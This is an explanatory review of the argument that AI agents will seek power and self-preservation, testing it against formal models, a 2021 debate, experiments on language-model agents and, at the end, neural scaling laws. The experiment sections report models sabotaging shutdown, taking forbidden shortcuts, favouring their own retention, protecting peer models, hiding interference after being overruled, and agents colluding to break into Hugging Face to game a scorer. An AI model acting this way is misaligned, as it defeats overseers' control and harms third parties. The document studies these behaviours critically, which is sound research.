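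A bias toward an act also does not make that act likely. People asked to name a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom choose either. Gallow concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's forecast weakly at best.

### Tarsney's defence of a narrower claim

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the idea contains an important truth and tries to state it exactly. In his model, a position gives an agent a set of lotteries, the probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about. A position with more power offers a wider set. A "random agent" maximizes expected utility. We know almost nothing about its goals, except that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of goals is ruled out and the agent is not indifferent to everything. Tarsney compares four meanings of "more power".

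| The stronger position offers | A random agent choosing between the two |
|---|---|
| every lottery the weaker one offers, and others | is more likely to choose the stronger |
| a range that extends beyond the weaker one's in every direction | is almost certain to choose the stronger |
| the same as the first row, after relabelling the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose the stronger |
| the same as the second row, after relabelling the outcomes | is more likely to choose the stronger |

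Survival usually fits the first row. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Tarsney therefore finds support for survival as a convergent goal. Gallow does not, because Gallow lets Sia value her own acts and the route to a result, so being destroyed and doing nothing count as different outcomes even if the rest of the world goes the same way. Tarsney looks only at final outcomes and notes that an agent with a strong aversion to seeking power could be an exception. Gallow's assumption seems more accurate for a machine trained to care about how it behaves.

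Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents choose. Take four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one of them, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each. In position B, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the others have 1/6 each. For an agent that is easy to please, with three good outcomes (value 1) and one bad one (value 0), A has an expected value of 1 and B has 5/6. For an agent that is hard to please, with one good outcome and three bad ones, A has 1/3 and B has 1/2. Which position is more attractive depends on how common each kind of agent is, and we don't know that if we know nothing about agents' goals.

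Most real choices involve such trade-offs. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict little about agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for near-total control and seeking power is risky. It becomes more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No other position could be better for an expected-utility maximizer, whatever it wants. Even then, the agent might not seek such power if its prospects were already very good or the attempt required giving up too much.

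### What expected utility had predicted

In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated these ideas in an online chat with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky's case relied on expected utility theory. He thought any system good enough at solving new problems would end up weighing outcomes by their value and probability, and that this would lead to the dangerous behaviour. They spent part of the session discussing what the theory had successfully predicted.

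Yudkowsky's first example was the Apollo space programme. Evolution had shaped creatures to run around the savanna, yet they had also gone to the moon. He took this as deep evidence that a general ability to steer towards outcomes carries over to new problems. Ngo said he was asking for successful predictions. Yudkowsky replied that the theory rarely gets credit for them because people have already noticed the obvious ones. He said evolutionary psychology, for example, predicts that people will enjoy sex, which no other theory of the mind specifically predicts, but critics dismiss this as common sense. Expected utility, he said, similarly predicts that people will want some things more than others, and that someone barred from one way of making money will look for another.

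Ngo answered that scientists have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits facts they already knew, and that advance predictions are the most reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said that there were only two major examples of general problem-solvers to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that anyone who refused to reason from them would end up using some unstated theory. Ngo thought that having only two examples made the lack of successful predictions about them more serious.

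They also disagreed about whether the demand was fair to mathematics. Ngo said probability theory had made novel predictions, such as most applications of the central limit theorem. The theorem explains why sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a novel prediction, but he thought this would be too easy and would not show whether such calculations appear inside advanced AI.

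Yudkowsky is right that old facts can support a theory, as Mercury's orbit did for general relativity. But Mercury's orbit favored general relativity over its rivals. Almost any account of human choice implies that people want some things more than others, so this fact is almost no evidence for expected utility theory over its rivals.

Yudkowsky said that if the question were one of thermodynamics, he would call the other side's proposal a perpetual motion machine and the debate would be over. He did not claim that kind of certainty, and added that the future is hard to predict. Thermodynamics, by contrast, sets a maximum efficiency for any heat engine. With a boiler at 500 kelvin and a condenser at 300, the maximum is 1 − 300/500, or 40%, and an engineer can build the engine and measure its efficiency.

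### Wentworth's bacteria

After the chat appeared online, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a test of utility theory without uncertainty, a simpler relative of expected utility theory. A bacterium needs resources such as energy, amino acids and membrane fats, and it can often convert one into another and back. Wentworth predicted that at any given time one could assign each resource a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

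This rules out, for example, a cell that runs three reactions at once, A to B, B to C and C to A, each using up one unit of energy. In such a cell, B would have to be worth at least as much as A plus a unit of energy, C at least as much as B plus a unit, and A at least as much as C plus a unit. Adding these up would make three units of energy worth nothing or less, which is impossible for a cell that needs energy. If biologists found such a loop, it would be a violation.

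Wentworth knew of no results either way, so this was a real advance prediction, and Ngo welcomed it. Wentworth also said that if he saw a violation, he would look for some unnoticed use that the loop served, much as Le Verrier looked for unseen matter. But he added that finding no such use would be a very big strike against the theory, so he could not keep explaining away a violation indefinitely.

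We would learn less about AI from a success than about the theory from a failure. Anyone who thinks natural selection works against waste already expects cells to avoid pointless loops, so seeing them do so would hardly favor the theory over that explanation. A bacterium could also pass the test without planning, whereas the worry about AI concerns systems that plan.

### Directions and magnitudes

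By the standard of the physical cases, the argument lacks a quantitative law. The formula *n*/(*n* + 1) gives a number, but *n* is the number of states the modeller chose to include. Splitting shutdown into several states changes the answer, and no measurement determines how to divide up the world. Mendeleev's averages were crude, but they used weights that chemists had measured. Tarsney says that estimating how much more likely an agent is to choose power would generally require a precise assumption about how its goals arose.

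The missing magnitudes matter because seeking power can fail. Suppose an agent values total control at 1 and failure at 0. If it can get 0.9 by cooperating, it should try to take control only if its chance of success is above 90%. If cooperating gives it 0.1, a chance above 10% is enough. The direction of the incentive is the same in both cases, but the agent may behave very differently.

Clark avoids counting goals. For any goal that takes time to achieve, shutdown before the end reduces how much of it the agent achieves. People's power to intervene is therefore a disadvantage to an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no benefit in correction. Neither Dreamland nor Gallow's random desires affect this reasoning. But Clark concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The incentive can also reverse, because an agent that is unsure of its goal,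 or that expects people to catch its mistakes, may gain by leaving them in control.

Tarsney replies to the demand for numbers that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. This is sound advice about precautions, but the 50% is not derived from the theory. By Meehl's reasoning, correctly predicting only the direction would give a Bayes factor of only about 2.

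### What would count against it

Omohundro predicts that the drives will appear unless someone counteracts them. If a system lets people turn it off, a defender of the argument can say that its training counteracted the drive for self-preservation, that it was not yet capable enough, or that it had no settled goal. Each explanation could be true, and together they can account for almost any single observation. Thorstad's third claim, about disempowering humanity, is even harder to test safely.

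A fairer test would fix these conditions beforehand. Researchers would take capable agents with many different goals, check that they understand shutdown would prevent success and have not been trained to accept it, and make shutdown easy to avoid. If most of the agents still regularly let shutdown stop their work, that would count heavily against the first step in the inference that agents will pursue what is useful to their goals. Clark lists four criteria that would count against the argument in *The Veto Variable*, but describes only one as testable with present methods.

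Unless the argument also predicted a rate of resistance, such a test would not be risky in the sense that the Neptune and omega-minus predictions were. A defender could interpret 5% resistance as a weak drive and 95% as a strong one.

### Whether trained systems pursue goals

The main background assumption is that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed, meaning that they choose actions for their expected contribution to some outcome. The mathematics usually requires more. Clark states that an agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer if it can compare any two outcomes, its preferences do not run in a circle, and they respond consistently to probabilities. Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents that lack a preference between some outcomes, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. Clark accepts that his argument would not apply to such agents.

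A common defence of the assumption is that inconsistent agents lose out. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. On this view, training should remove such inconsistencies, so highly trained systems should look like expected-utility maximizers. Tarsney uses the assumption but doubts this defence, because training can penalize only the losses that occur in training. If nobody offers the system a circular series of trades, its inconsistency causes no loss to penalize.

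People can test the assumption without relying on instrumental convergence. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) examined models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks that required combining several abilities towards a larger goal. Success alone would mostly measure ability, so the researchers tried to measure separately how fully each model used its abilities towards the goal. They found that most models were not fully goal-directed. The models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may be more goal-directed.

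The study tests part of the assumption. It measures how well a model pursues a goal someone has given it, while Omohundro and Bostrom are concerned with a goal that the system will keep pursuing when people want it to stop. A model could score highly in the study and still drop the task as soon as anyone asked. Measures of this kind also compare behaviour with one or more candidate goals, as Clark notes, so a good fit means that the system acts as if it had such a goal. It doesn't show whether the system would act on the same goal in unfamiliar circumstances, as the argument requires.

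### Does a proof need a track record?

Some defenders think it is a mistake to ask for a record of predictions, as Ngo did. One reader of the 2021 chat compared expected utility with the conservation of energy, which follows from the fact that the laws of physics do not change with time. On this view, someone who understands the derivation does not need a list of successful forecasts, and a critic should have to point to the step that fails.

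The defence is correct about the theorems. If the values in the small example are independent draws from the same range, the agent avoids shutdown with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), and no experiment could show otherwise. But a proof's conclusion is only as certain as its premises, and whether a trained system satisfies them depends on the system. Conservation of energy is secure because physicists have tested the laws it follows from in many ways. Einstein's 1911 calculation of the bending of light also followed from its premises, but gave only half the correct value.

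Ngo gave a similar reply in the later discussion. He said that although money flows, nobody can derive an economy's behaviour from the equations for fluids, and he wanted evidence that expected utility described AI better than those equations describe an economy. Yudkowsky objected to the question of whether the abstraction was powerful, and suggested asking instead how we know that a real thing is close to it. Astronomers could answer that question for Newton's planets with centuries of measured positions.

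## Measured behaviour of AI agents: do independent lines of evidence agree?

Supporters of instrumental convergence can point to four kinds of existing agent: people and their institutions, animals, game-playing programs, and AI agents that run on language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it becomes an agent when it can also act, for example by running commands on a computer. If such different agents sought the same means to a similar degree, for unrelated reasons, the thesis would have the kind of support that Perrin gave the existence of molecules when he got about the same value for Avogadro's number by separate methods.

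### People, animals and chess programs

People with very different aims want money and influence. This fits the thesis, but people also share desires, such as comfort and status, that money satisfies directly. Institutions have more varied goals, yet a hospital, an opera company and an army all ask for larger budgets. But institutions that fail to raise money tend to close, so the survivors would be good at raising it whatever their goals. Some also outlast their purpose. The American charity March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects after a vaccine arrived, which it would have had little reason to do if its survival had been only a means of ending polio.

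Animals flee predators, store food and defend territory. Natural selection favours these habits directly, so an animal need not work out that they are useful. Animals also give up survival when it stops serving reproduction, as Pacific salmon do when they swim upriver, spawn and die. This fits the idea that survival is a means to an end, but natural selection predicts it without the thesis. Natural selection also favours leaving more descendants in every species, so animals cannot show what agents with different final goals would do.

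Chess programs, including those that learned only by playing against themselves, usually try to keep their pieces and their freedom to move. No human desires or writings shaped the self-taught programs, which makes them valuable evidence. But each program has one goal, winning, and can make only legal moves.

Language-model agents can break the rules. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critical review from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an experiment in which researchers asked agents to beat a strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 tried in 8%. Most experiments designed to test the thesis now use agents of this kind.

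### The shutdown tests of 2025

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message said that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers changed the instructions and counted how often the model complied immediately in 1,000 runs of each version.

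| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

The 7% overstates the resistance, because the researchers counted any other action as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. In the version with a warning, whenever the model failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its main task or save its progress. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also showed no resistance in 500 runs each. As with the proton-decay searches, seeing no failures puts an upper limit on the true rate. If that rate were above 0.23%,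 the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs would be under 10%. The limit applies only to this wording, since Palisade also tried clearer instructions and still saw some resistance. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs.

The researchers concluded that the original test gave little evidence of a survival drive, since ambiguous instructions explained much of the behaviour. But under the thesis, an agent will resist shutdown when shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal, even if it has no survival drive. Consistent with this, Gemini complied every time once the maths was done. One reader argued in the comments that the models had reasoned just as the thesis predicts, and that a clear instruction had merely outweighed that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that this was only a narrow, task-dependent kind of instrumental convergence,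 and that the test gave no evidence of a general tendency to stay on.

The results fit the thesis, but they fit equally well with the model trying to obey two conflicting instructions from the same user. Both explanations predict resistance while the maths is unfinished and none afterwards, so the last row of the table has a Bayes factor of about 1 between them.

### When a shortcut helps

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations better. The researchers gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a machine closes down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling a shutdown control. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions,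 for a total of 1,680 runs. After each run, a program checked the state of the computer to see whether the agent had used the shortcut.

Agents used it in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table shows in how many of the 210 runs per condition they did so, calculated from the totals and differences the researchers report.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
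| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but with a vague rule | 14 |
| The same, with a task described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with a critical task described in existential terms | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points over the first condition. Making a permitted shortcut useless lowered the rate by 7.6 points. The second comparison is more informative because the rules stayed the same and only the shortcut's usefulness changed. Of the 18 shortcuts in that comparison, 17 were taken when the shortcut was useful. If usefulness made no difference, a split at least that uneven in that direction would occur about once in 14,000 tries. The runs share models and tasks, so the evidence is weaker than that probability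 implies, but it is still good evidence that usefulness matters.

Blocking the official route changed the agents' behaviour in the direction that expected utility theory predicts. When the route was open, agents finished nearly every task, so a shortcut offered little, but when it was blocked, they could not finish without breaking the rules. Even then, they took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five, whereas an agent that cared only about finishing would have taken it every time. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Calling the task critical made no difference, unsurprisingly, because the official route was open in those runs and already led to success.

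The shortcuts were also concentrated in a few models and tasks. Two Gemini models took 57 of the 86, while GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took none in 168 runs each. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the shortcuts. In a small follow-up, Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

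Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not think the results confirm the thesis. The agent's goal was always to finish the job a user gave it, so the experiment cannot show that agents with very different final goals would choose the same means. Some of the shortcuts, such as submitting a job from the wrong account, are also not attempts to secure the survival or resources that Bostrom had in mind.

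### Taking more power than the task needs

In a different experiment, *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether agents seek power they do not need. They made seven models the administrators of a simulated computer system and gave each the same ten maintenance tasks in a row. They repeated this ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. In two conditions, they told the model that it would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. Another AI model read the records and flagged any attempt to gain access, gather resources or avoid oversight beyond what the task required.

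The AI judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. After correction, the rate for each model ranged from 0 to 5.6%. When the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, the judge flagged every run, so it could recognise obvious cases, but it might have missed subtle ones. The reviewers checked only a sample of the unflagged tasks, found nothing wrong, and assumed the rest were also fine.

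The threat of termination did not increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 2% of tasks with no threat, 1% with the threat alone, and just over 2% when the researchers combined the threat with a warning that they would look for cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 did try to preserve itself, but by doing better work. It went back to repair tasks it had failed, and said openly that it was doing so to stay above 70%.

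Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 5.6%, partly because of confusion. The model could see the names of later tasks and sometimes began one without instructions, guessing what it involved. A count of actions that look like attempts to take on more power can therefore include mistakes.

Some models also refused to stop. The researchers gave the agent a code in advance, then sent a security alert that included the code and ordered the agent to abandon its task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs because it doubted that the message was genuine, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts as attempts to trick it. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. An agent protecting its task and an agent wary of impostors would both refuse the alert. Sending an equally suspicious message that didn't interfere with the task would help to tell them apart, because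 only the wary agent would refuse it.

### Deployed or candidate

Models showed much higher rates than in those two experiments in a test where they only gave advice. For *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace an AI system with one that scores slightly better. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when it had that role but switching when it was the replacement.

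Across 23 models, this rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and it exceeded 40% for 13 of them. Models often cited switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned when they played the old system, but dismissed those costs when they played the new one.

The rate depended heavily on wording. One version of Qwen3 had a rate of 76.6%, which fell to 67.9% when the researchers described the new system as an improved version of the old one, and to 32.1% when they told the model to accept replacement. Another version, which reasons at length before answering, had a rate of 33.2%. A low rate could also have an undesirable cause, since in a further test Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, including some with worse scores.

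Migliarini and colleagues interpret the reversals as self-preservation. A simpler explanation is that the model argues for whichever side the prompt assigns it. The researchers also tested a neutral role and found that the models' answers as the new system usually matched the neutral ones, while their answers as the old system often did not. This doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because the new system was always better on average, so a model arguing for it would usually agree with a neutral judge. A better control would be to have the model argue for another system facing replacement. If the reversals were just as common, the model's own survival could not be the cause.

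This test and SysAdmin have four models in common, though not always in the same version or setting.

| Model | Tasks with unneeded power-seeking (SysAdmin) | Reversals between roles |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.3% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 61.3% |

Grok 4 Fast is lowest on one measure and highest on the other. If both tests measured a general tendency of models to protect themselves and gain power, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. Four models are too few to rule out such a tendency, but these results do not show the kind of agreement Perrin found among his routes.

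### Protecting other models

Some models also protect one another without being asked to. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) report in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that every model they evaluated did this in some way, such as by introducing errors into its answers or disabling a shutdown process. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a related experiment in which models had to decide whether to allow their own shutdown. Adding another model to the scenario raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash.

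Researchers disagree about how much the prompts contribute to self-preserving behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found models' attempts to preserve themselves by sabotage fell to almost nothing when the prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, one of the peer-preservation researchers, told the magazine that her team's prompts contained no such language.

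Peer-preservation does not fit the thesis well, because saving another model is not an obvious means to the assigned goal. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom listed loyalty to similar systems among the convergent goals.

### Newer models in invented crises

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models as recent as Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a 2025 study, some of the same researchers found that models would blackmail a user in an invented scenario to avoid shutdown. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in its models.

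In one of the new scenarios, an agent runs experiments at an AI company. The message history shows that the agent has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, and that the project leader has overruled the objection. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, although many interfered openly.

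These rates do not estimate how often this behaviour happens in practice, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures. They developed this one mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They also wrote the agent's earlier objections into the scenario, so the model may have been continuing a role they had started. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

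### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest real incident so far happened in July 2026, when some of the agents OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from the evaluation group METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had exercises that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them.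 The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The report also lists less common reasons, including getting solutions to particular exercises and gaining access to shared computers or passwords.

Part of this evidence fits the thesis closely. Like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, these agents broke into other machines because they thought it would help them succeed. They knew the attack was outside their task. Agents with different exercises also worked together on general methods of cheating that would have helped them all. This is a small example of agents with different tasks adopting the same means.

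Other parts fit the thesis less well. Some agents risked failing their own exercise, or ended their run early, to get information for the others. Many of these agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and an agent that treats survival only as a means might accept the risk when it has little to lose. But the thesis gives such an agent no reason to help the others pass. METR attributes the help to a general inclination to help "peers", which resembles the peer-preservation in the experiments.

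The 700 attackers were also not independent observations, because they were in contact with one another and Greenblatt estimates that about 95% of the activity came from a single internal model. They all had the same goal, a passing score. The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can seek unauthorised access to achieve a goal, but much weaker evidence that agents with very different goals would do the same. It also does not show how often agents do this, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most of them never joined the message board.

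### The lesson of the signing chimpanzees

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its users do not share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and seemed to sign "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Excited researchers collected such examples without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded all the exchanges between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange.

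The critics see the same faults in some AI studies: striking anecdotes, unclear theories, missing control conditions, and words such as "pretending" that assume a mind behind the behaviour. Definitions matter in their chess example, where the study of cheating counted an unexpected move as a possible hack, though it might only have been a bad move. They also suggest a harmless version of the shutdown test, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, its behaviour would have the same form as wavering between a maths task and a shutdown order, but nobody would find it alarming. The critics do not think scheming is impossible, and they ask for better tests because they take the risk seriously.

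Controlled comparisons answer much of this criticism. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made a permitted shortcut useless, agents almost stopped taking it, a result that can't be dismissed as an anecdote or an alarming story. The DeepMind researchers used the same method when they moved the shutdown to the end of the task. Such comparisons show that an action's usefulness affects whether an agent takes it, whether or not the agent has desires. They do not show how the agent came to respond to usefulness, which determines whether the evidence is independent.

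### One source behind several kinds of evidence

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes countless people who lie, gather money and fight to stay alive. The critics think it reasonable to assume that models can copy such strategies. The writing also includes stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and essays arguing that real machines will do the same. If a model resists shutdown because the characters in its training text do, its behaviour adds no independent evidence to what we have from humans, much as Perrin's four radium and polonium values all relied on one count of particles.

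Another Fortune (2026) article reports that the peer-preservation researchers suggested models may be copying patterns in human writing about protecting loved ones, or even strangers. Copying explains peer-preservation more easily than usefulness does.

Agents that take shortcuts only when these help may still be imitating people, because human writing shows people doing the same. This may not matter much for predicting next year's language models, since they will probably learn from similar text, and an agent's theft of credits is real even if it learned to steal from people. But the thesis is about agents with almost any final goal, including some quite unlike people. For those agents, evidence from systems that imitate people is only as good as evidence from people.

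To separate the two explanations, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without writing about AI systems that resist control, then compare them in the same shutdown test. A large difference would show that much of the resistance came from that writing. Removing all human examples of ambition or self-defence would be much harder, because they appear throughout what people write.

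Evidence from animals and from chess programs that learned by playing themselves does not share this source. But those programs all pursue one goal, and natural selection has shaped every animal directly for survival. The remaining evidence comes from people and language models, whose goals are more varied, but these two lines of evidence are not independent of each other.

### What agreement would look like

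Perrin could compare his results because each was an estimate of Avogadro's number. The experiments on AI agents measure different things: shortcuts, unneeded power and reversals of advice. None of these has an obvious counterpart in the behaviour of a salmon or a charity. Tarsney argues that agents' options cannot always be ranked by power without knowing what the agents want, so power will not serve as the common quantity.

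It might be better to measure how much an agent will give up to delay being shut down. Suppose an agent's job is to deliver parcels, and a notice says it will be switched off before it can deliver the last 50. The rules let it delay the shutdown by giving up parcels it has already delivered. Researchers raise the number required until the agent refuses, then divide the largest number it gave up by 50. An agent that cares only about deliveries should be willing to give up as many as 50, which gives a ratio of 1. An agent that never gives up any has a ratio of 0, and one that gives up more than 50 seems to value staying on for its own sake. Researchers could repeat the test with other goals, such as collecting coins or building walls, always measuring what the agent gives up in units of its goal.

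Researchers could give the same test to people playing a game for money, to language models, and to programs that learned by trial and error in simulated worlds without any human text. The training must not include the choice being tested, or the test would show only that the agent had learned the answer. If the theory were false and every ratio from 0 to 2 were equally likely, three unrelated kinds of agent would all come within 0.1 of 1 about once in 1,000 tries.

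The same test would help detect copying. If people typically stopped paying at 30 parcels, their ratio would be 0.6. A language model that merely imitated them should also give about 0.6, but there would be no reason to expect that figure from a program that had never seen human text.

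## Neural scaling laws

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's error to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Developers can use these laws to predict the error of a network they have not yet trained, whereas the researchers who counted shortcuts and shutdown refusals had no formula for predicting the rate. Developers rely on the laws when they decide how to spend large sums on training, and researchers have tested some of them by predicting a result before producing it.

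### Loss and computation

The error in these laws is the loss, the measure that training reduces. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Researchers average this over a long text that the model did not see in training. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and with a probability of one quarter the loss would be 1.39. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

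The simplest law is

L = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the excess loss, and researchers choose A and the exponent α to fit the models they have already trained. As Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, a power law makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which is easy to extend.

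The exponents are small. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Halving the excess loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation.

A second form separates the size of the network from the amount of data:

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the amount of training data. Every token passes through the network, so the computation, C, is proportional to N × D, and a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger network and more data. At the best choice, N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and the excess loss falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this form to language models and got α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These values make αβ/(α+β)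 about 0.15, so ten times the computation cuts the excess loss by about 30%.

### Forecasts made before training

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that it had forecast the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. The forecast matched the actual loss, but OpenAI published both together, so outsiders had to trust its claim that the forecast came first.

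Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, tested the two-variable law in particle physics. Their networks learned to classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions. They fitted the law to 136 small training runs, the largest of which used 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. They then predicted the loss of five larger models before training them with up to 113 times as much computation.

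| Parameters (millions) | Operations | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7807 | 0.7859 |
| 35 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7732 | 0.7706 |
| 67 | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7678 | 0.7675 |
| 126 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.7633 | 0.7634 |
| 397 | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.7567 | 0.7583 |

The largest error was 0.66% and the average was 0.26%. These percentages overstate the law's accuracy because the losses barely differ. Guessing 0.77 for all five models would have been within about 2% every time. A harder test is to predict the improvement from the smallest model to the largest. The law predicted that the loss would fall by 0.024, and it fell by 0.028, an error of about 13%. That is still a good result for a formula extended a hundredfold, and the researchers reported every prediction, which makes it easy to check.

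The constants in the scaling law differ from one subject to another. For jets, Uslu and colleagues found a data exponent of only 0.06, and their two exponents combine to about 0.047, close to the 0.05 in the worked example. By a rule of thumb from language models, the best network size for their data would be about 50 million parameters. Their own fit gave 100,000 or fewer, though that is outside the range they tested.

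People usually care less about loss than about whether a model gets answers right. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a law to test accuracy directly. If Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for lucky guesses, their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α

For example, a model that gets 60% right has −log Q = 0.51. If α were 0.2, ten times the computation would reduce this to 0.32, or about 72% accuracy. The researchers fitted the formula separately to each of twelve tests and predicted the scores of larger models, which used up to 6.7 times as much computation as those in the fit. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 for a set of science questions to 5.6 for school mathematics problems.

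They also tried a rival formula, a power law whose slope changes at some point. Its average error was 2.5 points, but it beat the simple formula on six of the twelve tests. The forecasts were useful whichever formula was right, but they gave little evidence for one over the other.

### Two laws that disagreed

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential scaling laws for language models. They concluded that the best model size grows as about the 0.73 power of the training computation. In 2022 Hoffmann's team put the exponent at about 0.5. For a hundredfold increase in computation, the 2020 law implies a model 29 times larger trained on 3.5 times the data, while the 2022 law implies a tenfold increase in both.

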